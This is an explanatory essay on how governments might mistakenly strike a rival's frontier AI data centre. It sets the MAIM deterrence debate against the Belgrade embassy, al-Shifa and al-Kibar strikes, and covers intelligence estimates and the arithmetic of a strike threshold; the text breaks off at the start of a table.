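# Safeguards against mistaken strikes on AI projects: intelligence analysis, decision delays and tests of the rival

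## What a strike on a rival's AI project is and how it could be mistaken

A preventive strike is an attack that a state makes to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. It differs from a pre-emptive strike, in which the attacker believes the rival is about to attack and tries to hit first. States have carried out preventive strikes on nuclear reactors and suspected weapons plants. Since 2025 strategists have openly discussed striking a frontier AI project, which is an effort to train or run AI systems at or near the most capable level in the world. The most likely target would be a data centre, a large building full of specialised chips that need a lot of power and cooling.

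A government that ordered such an attack would be acting on a belief about something it could not see directly. The strike would be mistaken if that belief was false because the government had the wrong site, misread the site's purpose, or misjudged how close and dangerous the programme was. Governments have procedures that might catch the error in time. They can protect analysts from political pressure, have rival teams assess the same evidence, make leaders wait, question the other side, or demand an inspection. As far as the public knows, no state has yet attacked a rival's frontier AI project to stop a jump in capability, so nobody has tried these procedures in an AI case. The evidence on them comes mostly from nuclear, chemical and conventional cases, and applies only partly to AI.

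In a hypothetical case, State A suspects that a data-centre campus in State B is about to produce an AI system that would leave A at B's mercy.

### Why a state might attack

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. Some strategists think the first state to control such a system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overpower all other states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks that follow from this belief. A state that thinks AGI would let its adversary dominate others has a reason to go to war before the adversary develops it, and the reason is stronger when the adversary cannot credibly promise to leave others alone afterwards.

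The best-known version of the argument is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) breaks the reasoning into steps. Sole control of superintelligence would probably bring geopolitical dominance. The major powers understand this and watch each other's progress. A state that detects a rival getting close will therefore sabotage the rival's project, and since every state can foresee the sabotage, none openly races for dominance.

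MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two have different triggers, which affects how mistakes could happen. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is a discrete event. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival finishes an AI project, so the decision to strike depends on someone's judgment of how far the research has progressed.

The possible actions begin with espionage, which supplies the warning, and run up to bombing. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks the hostile ones by severity:

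1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections
3. repeated assassinations of leading researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a continent

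He thinks the likelihood falls steeply as one goes down the list.

Delaney also estimates probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads and China is the attacker. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if America alone had superintelligence. Given that expectation, he puts the chance that China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months at about 60%, and given both, the chance that the United States backs down at about 60%. Multiplying the three (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives roughly a 25% chance that MAIM describes what will happen. The first two, which cover the attacks themselves, multiply to 42%. These are one researcher's guesses, and he treats the premises as largely independent while conceding that China would be less willing to attack if it expected a fierce response. The sequence starts with what China believes about the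 American project, which Delaney points out is closely related to the truth about the project but not identical with it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a state would strike a rival's AI project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to picture either of them starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But the paper also points out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. By its account, a strike would become especially likely if a rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves at an explosive rate. Such improvement may be hard to identify, since the paper describes current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often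 inaccurate.

### The argument in late 2026

For its first year, this debate was mainly about deterrence theory. It moved closer to government planning on 27 August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines what the United States and China would do. Its nine recommendations include that Washington hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it build a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

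In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Bombing is the last option and, he writes, the most dangerous. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he told an online event in early September that he wants Washington to begin assessing what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures, with the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency among those doing the work.

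That request is preparation for an attack. A careful government would also make it to avoid a mistaken attack, because a standard of proof written down in calm conditions is harder to lower in a crisis.

In reply, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how someone might or might not use them in future. The risk of war would exist even if American intelligence were perfect, but his second objection is about error, since the strike would rest on a forecast of use that could be wrong. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and Azernews relayed the view that AGI "remains a fantasy". The previous December, a commentary from CNAS (2025) had described military pre-emption as one extreme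 of the AGI debate and urged humility, arguing that no one knows whether AGI is possible.

The Chinese press treated the report as a proposal to attack. Global Times, a state newspaper, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and argued that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. It also stressed CNAS's closeness to the US government. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (Guancha 观察者网, 2026) carried the complaint that the report uses a technology nobody has yet built to justify hitting civilian sites, and so pushes technological competition towards hot war. Both accounts overstate the recommendation, which was for an exercise. The reaction still matters because a government that has read such coverage may take a later question about one of its data centres as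 the first move of an attack.

By then Iran had already hit data centres with missiles, striking Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. TechRadar writes that the missiles knocked some American warfighting capabilities offline, though it gives no details. In May, Fortune (2026) reported the argument that data centres are an essential part of the Pentagon's arsenal. The Gulf strikes were wartime attacks on infrastructure, not attempts to stop an AI breakthrough. They are good evidence that a commercial data centre is vulnerable to ordinary weapons, but no evidence that an attacker can identify the one campus where a decisive system is being trained. A wartime attacker only needs to know who owns a building and what depends on it.

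### Estimates, likelihood and confidence

State A's leaders would ask for an intelligence estimate rather than decide from raw satellite pictures. An estimate is a formal judgment by analysts about something that nobody can observe directly. A good one states two things that readers easily confuse: likelihood, which is how probable the claim is, and confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are.

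Suppose the analysts estimate a 60% chance that the campus will finish a decisive system within a year. If they have an informant in the laboratory, intercepted test results and matching records of chip deliveries, they may have high confidence in that estimate, and one more satellite photograph will hardly change it. If they have only the size of the buildings and a boast from an executive, the estimate may still be 60%, but their confidence is low and a single new fact could move the estimate to 20% or 90%. Leaders who hear only "60%" cannot tell these situations apart, even though a week spent gathering more evidence is far more useful in the second.

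Analysts can raise a false alarm by judging a harmless project dangerous, or miss a project that is dangerous. AI Frontiers gives an example of a false alarm in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. A missed alarm could occur if spy agencies failed to notice that a rival had adopted a powerful new model architecture. Something a little like this happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built at much lower cost than comparable American ones, and senior US policymakers professed surprise. R1 was nowhere near a decisive system, so the episode shows only that analysts who count chips can overlook progress from better algorithms.

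With the same evidence, a government can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If A's analysts sound the alarm at weaker signs, they will miss fewer real threats but raise more false alarms. Better evidence or reasoning can reduce both kinds of error, which is the aim of most safeguards. The strike threshold is how probable the danger must be before a strike has a better expected result than restraint. It is a separate calculation, based on the harm that could follow from either choice.

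The safeguards mainly take time, and the disputants disagree about how fast AI will move. Delaney expects that a takeoff lasting months to years would leave a rival time to notice and respond. AI Frontiers warns of a breakthrough so quick that a frightened government must either attack on the information it has or wait for clearer information that may come too late. A few weeks of checking would do little harm in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one each week would add to the risk of missing a real threat, and officials will want to skip the checks.

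### Wrong place, wrong function, wrong danger

A false alarm can enter through quite different mistakes, and a procedure that catches one may be useless against another.

The simplest mistake is to hit the wrong place. State A may have an old address, confuse two similar campuses, or identify the right company but the wrong building. An AI project, unlike a reactor, may also be spread over several sites, so A could bomb a building that did belong to the programme and leave most of the programme running.

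State A may also identify the right building but be wrong about what it does. The chips that train a frontier model can also serve a chatbot to millions of customers or run a weather forecast, and the halls look much alike from above. AI Frontiers recounts that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang urged states to learn to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable use, to avoid "maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services". AI Frontiers doubts that either Washington or Beijing would make that distinction accurately and in time.

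The hardest mistake to catch is misjudging how near or how dangerous the programme is. Here A has found the right campus, and B really is training a frontier system there, but the system is years from being decisive or never will be. CNAS argues that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable, and that a state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth and military power, which may sometimes prove unworkable. On intentions, it finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Delaney adds that there is no clear red line. Even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research, happens gradually, and a state could enlarge its training runs in steps so small that none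 looks like the moment to act. Photographs cannot show how near or how dangerous the programme is, and even inspectors inside the building could observe only some of the relevant evidence.

The case for a strike needs all three judgments to be right, so their uncertainties multiply. Say that A's analysts are 95% sure of the location. If the location is right, they are 80% sure that the campus trains frontier models, and if that is right too, they put the chance that the system is near and decisive at 50%. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

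0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.38

None of the three figures looks alarming in a briefing, but the claim that would justify the attack is more likely false than true. A leader who hears about the location first, in great detail and with excellent pictures, may become much more confident in that claim than the figures justify.

### From raw evidence to an order

In an orderly government the evidence about State B's campus would pass through these stages, and each safeguard acts at a particular one.

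1. **Collection.** A's agencies gather satellite images, purchase records, intercepted messages and reports from informants. B may be feeding them false material, for instance to make its progress look slower than it is.
2. **Analysis.** Analysts ask which explanation fits the evidence. Rules that keep them independent of their leaders work here against politicization, the bending of judgments to fit what policymakers want. Structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures, make the reasoning visible enough for someone else to attack.
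3. **The estimate.** The analysts state a likelihood and a confidence level. Numerical probabilities stop "probably" from meaning 55% to the writer and 90% to the reader, and pooling several people's judgments can cancel some individual errors.
4. **Challenge.** A second team works through the same evidence separately, which is competitive analysis, or a red cell argues against the prevailing view or reasons as B would.
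5. **Decision.** Leaders weigh the estimate against the strike threshold. A required delay, if the law or a standing rule imposes one, holds them here while new evidence comes in.
6. **Contact with the rival.** A sends a clarification request, a formal question about the suspicious activity. If the answer does not satisfy it, A can demand an inspection or issue an ultimatum, which sets a deadline and threatens force. For the United States and China some of the machinery may be on the way: CNAS notes that after their leaders met in May 2026, both told their representatives to set up a channel for AI talks.
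7. **The order.** Commanders choose weapons and exact aim points. A wrong-place error can enter even now, after a sound estimate, because the people who pick aim points are usually not the people who wrote it.

In real governments, these steps overlap. Military planners draw up target lists long before analysts finish any estimate, and a leader who has already seen a workable plan may read the estimate differently. Governments can also issue ultimatums while their analysts are still arguing.

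The list also fits bombing better than it fits the milder actions that Delaney considers more likely, such as cyberattacks and covert sabotage. A government would find these easiest to order, and they would go through the fewest checks. A state planning one has a strong reason to skip the sixth stage, since asking B about the campus would tell B where to look for intruders. It may also keep the operation so secret that few outside analysts see the evidence, which weakens the fourth stage.

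## Three strike decisions and the checks that preceded them

Outsiders can seldom reconstruct how a government checked a target before attacking it, but they partly can for three strikes because officials had to explain themselves afterwards. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade while aiming at a different building. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which officials believed was making an ingredient of nerve gas. In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a building at al-Kibar in Syria that American analysts were sure was a nuclear reactor, though they had little evidence that it belonged to a weapons programme.

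Only the al-Kibar strike was fully preventive. The bombing in Belgrade was an ordinary wartime attack, and the al-Shifa strike was partly retaliation for al-Qaeda's attacks on two American embassies in East Africa earlier that month. But all three decisions depended on what a particular building was.

### Belgrade: from a street address to the wrong building

In the spring of 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, CIA officers proposed striking the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. They had its address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress that July that the officers had three maps, none of which showed the directorate (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese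 Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

An officer in Washington therefore worked out the position with a land-navigation method that the US military teaches for finding distant or inaccessible points. Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state whom President Clinton sent to Beijing to explain the bombing, described the steps (Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*):

1. The officer marked three buildings whose addresses were on record: two hotels and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
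2. From these the officer drew parallel lines across to Bulevar Umetnosti.
3. The officer assumed that house numbers ran the same way on parallel streets, and read off where number 2 ought to be.

The numbers did not run the same way. The point fell on the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the real directorate.

Several groups then carried out target validation, the checking of a proposed target before commanders approve it. The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file that went to the military contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was correct. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, testified the same day that officials approving a target did not normally ask whether its location was correct (Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese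 Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). He said they asked whether it was legitimate, what its loss would do to the enemy and who else might get hurt. He thought senior officers would have objected if the file had included the method used to locate the building.

A second safeguard was the no-strike list of embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship that bombers must avoid. The list had the Chinese embassy at its old address. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every relevant American database still placed it about four miles away in the old city. Pickering told the Chinese that the agencies had not built the target and no-strike databases independently, so both contained the same outdated entry and comparing them could not reveal the error. European Command's check was similarly circular, because it compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst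 had entered in the database.

The correct address was in the Belgrade phone book. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its location, but nobody had copied the address into the databases. Tenet explained that the agencies built their databases to catalogue targets, not sites to avoid, and that maintenance was often the first work they cut when money was short. Nobody asked the government employees who knew where the embassy was, because the reviewers did not know the strike involved an embassy.

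One intelligence officer suspected a mistake. The target was not part of his job, and he had heard of it by chance, but he remembered seeing information that put the directorate a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found material that tended to confirm it. He left for two days of training before he could pass this on, not yet knowing that the building was on the target list. When he returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, he learned that the strike was set for that night. He failed to reach his contact, got through to another officer in Naples and found that the aircraft was already on its way. No senior manager heard about the problem in time, and according to the CIA testimony, people at the European end say they took him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target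 belonging to the directorate.

The officer had doubts for three days, with evidence to support them, but they never reached anyone who could stop the attack. He had no procedure for putting a hold on the target while someone checked it. He suspected only that it was the wrong building, not that it was an embassy, which may have made the matter sound less urgent. Shortly before midnight, a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs, which hit where the crew had aimed them. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 embassy staff.

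Hamre presented the error as rare. NATO struck more than 900 targets and caused unintended damage in 30 cases, and he knew of no other case in which planners had placed a legitimate target in the wrong building. But that record mostly reflects the military's usual procedure. The embassy was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). Tenet said that the agency had no written guidelines for such work and that the case set a precedent. One error in 900 is a poor guide to the reliability of a first strike on a rival's AI project, because that would also be new work, probably done by a few specialists in secret.

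China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) says it was impossible that Washington did not know where the embassy was, illogical to use an army field method, and inconceivable that every level of review had failed. After the CIA punished several employees and dismissed one of them, China replied in the Foreign Ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) that the two buildings looked totally different and that the US account was "hard for people to believe". Columbia Journalism Review recounts that the British newspaper The Observer and a partner paper, citing unnamed military and intelligence sources, also claimed that Western officials had struck the embassy deliberately, because it was relaying Yugoslav army communications. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary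 of state, called the story "balderdash".

The American account is more credible for being detailed and embarrassing to the agencies that gave it, but it comes from the party that dropped the bombs and rests largely on records that outsiders cannot inspect. China suspended talks on human rights and postponed military contacts and arms-control consultations. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the casualties and $28 million for the property. If American weapons hit the wrong building on a Chinese data-centre campus, the strike would this time be on China's own soil, and an honest explanation would probably meet the same disbelief.

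### Al-Shifa: a case built on one soil sample

In April 2000, after reading about the punishments over Belgrade, Clinton asked whether the CIA had also picked the wrong target for the earlier strike in Sudan. Two members of the National Security Council staff prepared an answer for Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, to send him (Clarke and McCarthy (2000), in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*). The declassified memo shows the basis for the case against the factory.

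American officials had believed that al-Shifa was involved in chemical weapons, was part of Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, and had ties to Osama bin Laden. Their physical evidence was soil that an agent had collected next to the plant. A laboratory found that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that the agent supposedly took the sample two months before the attack and that the analysis followed a month later. Officials disclosed little else about the sample.

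Clinton decided with a small circle of advisers. The White House counterterrorism staff had already written that bin Laden had invested in a plant in Sudan and "almost certainly" had access to VX made there. Analysts at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research strongly doubted the evidence. It is unclear whether Clinton ever heard this from them. The released copy of Berger's answer lacks a page, but the remaining pages discuss only doubts from the press and the factory's owner, not from government analysts.

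The memo also shows how much the three beliefs depended on one another. Before the strike, the intelligence agencies had assessed that al-Shifa belonged to the military corporation, based partly on the soil sample and partly on the corporation's work on chemical weapons and its links to bin Laden. The factory's connection to bin Laden was in turn inferred partly from its membership of the corporation. A leader hearing the three findings might think that each supported the others, when all of them relied on the same soil sample.

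Suppose, for illustration, that each finding has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or under 1%. If all three depend on the same sample and are right or wrong together, it is 20%. Al-Shifa was between these two cases, because there was some separate evidence of a tie to bin Laden. A former money manager for bin Laden said that bin Laden had invested in the factory, and its general manager lived in a house that bin Laden had once occupied. But neither would show that anyone was making chemical weapons there.

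Other evidence fitted an innocent explanation about as well as a guilty one. Al-Shifa officials had dealt with Iraqis connected to Iraq's VX programme, but the factory also had a contract to supply Iraq with veterinary drugs under the United Nations' oil-for-food scheme, which could explain the contacts. According to the UN, the factory never delivered the drugs.

The public case began to weaken within hours. An American official had told reporters that the government had seen no commercial products from the plant, The Independent reported. But it was the largest pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, with more than 300 workers making human and veterinary medicines, according to Encyclopedia.pub, which reports that the strike killed one employee and wounded eleven people. Berger acknowledged that the government did not know at the time that ownership had passed to a businessman named Salah Idris.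 Later intelligence described Idris as a financial front man for bin Laden, though a few sources denied any link.

The soil sample drew several objections. Officials had said that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, but the international body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty contradicted them, according to a New York Times report relayed by WSWS (1998), a socialist news site hostile to the strike. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months earlier, whereas a lawful target must be serving a military purpose when it is attacked. It called for a search of the factory.

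The chemist Thomas Tullius then reported on new samples taken for the factory's owner at 13 locations on the site, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole plant. According to WSWS (1999), several leading laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product. WSWS also reports that National Security Council officials refused to let independent analysts verify the government's own evidence.

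Tullius's results make it much harder to believe that the factory had been producing the chemical in quantity. They do not prove that the CIA's sample was false, since his samples came from other spots and were taken after the attack. Testing part of the original sample at a laboratory that both sides trusted might have narrowed the dispute, but Washington never allowed it.

Berger still thought the strike was right. He told Clinton that it rested on "incomplete, but persuasive" information, and he cited bin Laden's determination to kill Americans and his interest in chemical weapons. These were good reasons to fear a chemical attack and to take weak evidence seriously, but they were little evidence of what went on in one factory in Khartoum. In Berger's argument, the seriousness of the threat made up for gaps in the evidence about the factory. American officials later conceded that the evidence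 had been less solid than they first portrayed it. Nobody has publicly confirmed that al-Shifa made anything but medicine.

### Al-Kibar: a certain reactor with an uncertain purpose

American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and the officials who handled the Syrian case in 2007 were determined not to repeat the error. The agencies had followed contacts between Syria and North Korean nuclear officials for years. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in eastern Syria, and they found a large building near the Euphrates in satellite images. Analysts could see no heavy power supply, ventilation or cooling system from outside, and they could not tell what the building was for.

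In April 2007 Israeli officials brought Washington dozens of photographs taken inside and around the building. The photographs showed what looked like a copy of North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* uses interviews with senior officials to reconstruct the review that followed.

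The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how analysts first checked that the photographs showed the right place. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls against satellite images of the site. They could also trace a ventilation duct from one interior photograph out through a window and find the same duct in the satellite images. The photographs and satellite images were separate sources that could have contradicted each other, unlike the databases in the Belgrade case.

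The analysts also considered other explanations for the building. It had no power lines to carry electricity, no fuel storage or turbines for an oil-fired plant, and no pipes to irrigate fields. It was less suited to research than nuclear facilities Syria already had. They also considered whether North Korea might be building the reactor in Syria for its own use, and judged this unlikely.

Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, still wanted an outside challenge, so intelligence chiefs set up two red teams that had not worked on the case before. One was a private-sector expert on nuclear programmes with a top-secret clearance, assigned to argue that the building was a reactor. He received the images without being told where the site was, and within days he reported that it was a North Korean reactor. The other was a team of senior CIA weapons analysts, whom the agency's director, Michael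 Hayden, ordered to prove that the building was something else. They spent a week considering whether it was for chemical weapons or missiles, or was a vanity project of the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. Their best alternative explanation was that Assad had built a fake reactor because he wanted someone to bomb it.

Zenko presents this as red teaming at its best, and it does seem to have been a serious attempt, but it had limits. The sceptical team came from the CIA, which also led the original review, and the expert who confirmed the reactor had an assignment that pointed him towards that answer. Keeping the location from him was a better safeguard, because he could not rely on what he knew about Syria. The photographs were such strong evidence that almost any competent group would probably have reached the same conclusion, so this success gives little idea of how red teams perform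 when the evidence is mixed.

The review was most useful in separating what the evidence proved from what it suggested. The agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor and medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They also believed that its plutonium was for weapons, but with low confidence. An official told reporters that the low rating reflected a lack of direct evidence of a weapons programme, not a judgement that the claim was improbable. The analysts could see no other sensible use for the plutonium. But they had not found a reprocessing plant, which a state would need to separate plutonium from used fuel before it could build a bomb. One of the officials conceded that the project made no sense without such a plant.

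Unlike the doubt in the Belgrade case, this one reached the president. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack on a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". The intelligence was probably not his only reason. Zenko writes that Bush's main concern was the damage to American interests if he attacked another Muslim country, and the low rating supported a choice he may have preferred anyway. The CIA considered sabotaging the reactor but warned that sabotage would probably fail. Bush then chose diplomacy. The United States would take the evidence to the UN Security Council and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and press Syria to dismantle the reactor under verification. The officials at the briefing said they had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force.

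Israel did not wait, because it regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and time seemed short. The reactor's cooling-water system looked complete from outside by early August, so the reactor might have started at any point, although American analysts thought it more likely to need weeks or months of testing first. Israeli jets destroyed it on 6 September. American officials said that Israel had neither sought nor received US approval.

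The two governments had shared their intelligence and reached opposite decisions, because they disagreed about how much risk they could bear. Nobody can say whether diplomacy would have worked, though Syria's later behaviour gives some reason to doubt it. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) recounts that Syria demolished what was left of the building and denied that it had been a reactor, and that the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations in 2011. But Syria had little to gain from admitting what the building was after it had been destroyed. Assad might have answered differently while it was still standing and under threat.

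Better evidence emerged 19 years after the strike. Assad fell in late 2024, and in July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about another hidden site. Inspectors tore down walls there and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). About 55 tonnes were already in fuel rods (Al-Monitor, 2026). The IAEA confirmed that the bombed building was an unfinished reactor and that its fuel had come from inside Syria (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). When reporters asked in 2008 where Syria would get the uranium, American officials had no answer they could give.

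So the Americans lacked at least some of the evidence in 2007 because Syria had hidden it. The finds make a weapons programme more likely, and nothing in them suggests that the Israeli strike was a mistake. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the reactor a "very serious proliferation concern" but still said that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". Bush had asked his agencies to vouch for a purpose that the inspectors would not confirm even after entering the sites.

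### The same errors at a data centre

State A might easily find State B's main campus. Hamre contrasted an oil refinery, whose size and shape stand out in any picture, with an office building in a city, which is much harder to locate. A large campus with its own power substation and cooling plant is more like the refinery. But B's laboratory might rent a hall in a shared building, and A might know of the hall only from a contract or a company's postal address. Someone in A's government would then have to turn that address into an aim point, as the officer in Washington did. Hamre's proposed remedy would also work well here. The target file should state how the analysts located the building, so that a reviewer can question the method.

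A no-strike list would protect less than it does in an ordinary war. American databases were still wrong three years after the Chinese embassy moved, and a data centre's customers can change in a day with no outward sign. The list may also include a hospital but omit the building that houses the servers with its patient records.

If A had the right building but the wrong workload, the case might closely resemble al-Shifa. Suppose an informant reports a large purchase of advanced chips, and A's analysts infer that the campus is training a frontier model. They then cite the supposed training run as evidence that a military laboratory controls the site, and the laboratory's involvement as evidence that the system is a weapon. Leaders would hear three worrying findings, all based on one purchase that a cloud company might also have made. Human Rights Watch's objection about timing would be stronger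 here, since B could finish a training run or move it elsewhere between the report and the attack. The dispute afterwards would also be harder to settle, because the record of what a computer was doing may be lost with the machine, whereas Tullius could still take samples from the ruins of a factory.

Identifying the right site without knowing its purpose is the hardest of these situations, and probably the most likely between two major AI powers. A's analysts might have high confidence that the campus trains frontier models but low confidence that those models will be decisive or that B means to use them against A. The Syrian reactor's design suited plutonium production and little else, whereas a frontier model can serve businesses, scientists and an army at the same time.

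Analysts in 2007 also knew that the missing piece was a way to separate plutonium, which every plutonium bomb programme needs. The nearest equivalent for AI may be turning a capable system into military power, which CNAS regards as a separate and uncertain step. If A saw no sign of that work, B might be hiding it, might not have started it or might not plan to do it. Photographs from inside the building confirmed that it was a reactor, but photographs from inside B's data centre would show A only servers.

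## How sure a government should be before it strikes

State A's analysts will never be certain about a campus full of servers, so its leaders have to decide how much doubt they can accept. They can work this out by comparing the loss to expect from striking with the loss to expect from holding back. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that State B's project is dangerous
- *L*, the loss to A if a dangerous project succeeds
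- *q*, the chance that a strike stops a dangerous project
- *W*, the cost of striking, including civilian deaths, retaliation and the risk of a wider war

If A holds back, its expected loss is *pL*. If it strikes, it pays *W* for certain, and it still suffers *L* if the project is dangerous and the strike fails. That makes its expected loss *W* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Striking is better when

*W* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*

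which simplifies to *pqL* > *W*. Dividing by *qL* gives the strike threshold:

*p* > *W* / (*qL*)

Suppose A's leaders set *L* at 100 and, on the same scale, *W* at 30. They think missiles have an even chance of stopping the project, so *q* is 0.5 and the threshold is 30 / (0.5 × 100), or 60%. An adviser then points out that B has probably copied its model to a second site. This lowers *q* to 0.25 and raises the threshold to 30 / (0.25 × 100), or 120%. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the strike would be a mistake even if A had complete proof that the project was dangerous, though a leader who considered only whether the threat was real might still order it.

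Even 0.25 may be generous, because a strike may only delay a project. If B could rebuild in a year, A should count towards *q* only the chance that something useful happens in that year, such as an agreement on limits or A catching up. Delaney notes that advanced chips sit in a few large sites that are fairly easy to sabotage, but that a determined state could move its work underground or spread training over many places.

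### How 80% becomes 20%

The value of *p* combines several judgments, so their uncertainties multiply. If A's analysts take the location as settled, and judge how close the system is separately from how powerful it would be, they might estimate:

- The campus houses B's frontier project: 80%.
- If it does, the project is close to a decisive system: 50%.
- If both are true, the system really would be decisive: 50%.

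0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.20

With *p* at 20%, A is far below its 60% threshold. Its expected loss is 20 if it holds back and 40 if it strikes (30 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100). Proving the first claim would raise *p* only to 25%. Without that proof, the analysts would need to be about 87% sure of each of the other two claims to reach 60%.

Multiplying the figures can also make a danger look too small. An analyst has to estimate the second and third figures as if the earlier claims were true, which people find hard. An informant's report of a breakthrough in B's laboratory makes it more likely both that the system is close and that it would be decisive. An analyst who revises only one figure will underestimate *p*.

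A's list also leaves out what B would do with the system. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, divide a foreign government's fear of American AI into three uncertain beliefs: that AI can give a state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. If A thought there was a 50% chance that B would use a decisive system against it, *p* would fall from 20% to 10%. Patell and Guest argue that the United States might therefore keep a rival below its threshold for preventive war by making it only somewhat more confident of American restraint.

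A could also mistake a company's ambitions for those of its government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A government that reasons this way may read a firm's boast to investors as evidence of a national plan.

### Likelihood and confidence in the briefing room

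Leaders may misread even a careful estimate of *p*. In ordinary speech, "I'm confident that B is close" means that B is probably close, so a reader can easily take "high confidence" to mean "high probability". Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) bars American intelligence agencies from mixing the two. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

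For likelihood, ICD 203 gives analysts a fixed set of terms, each tied to a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
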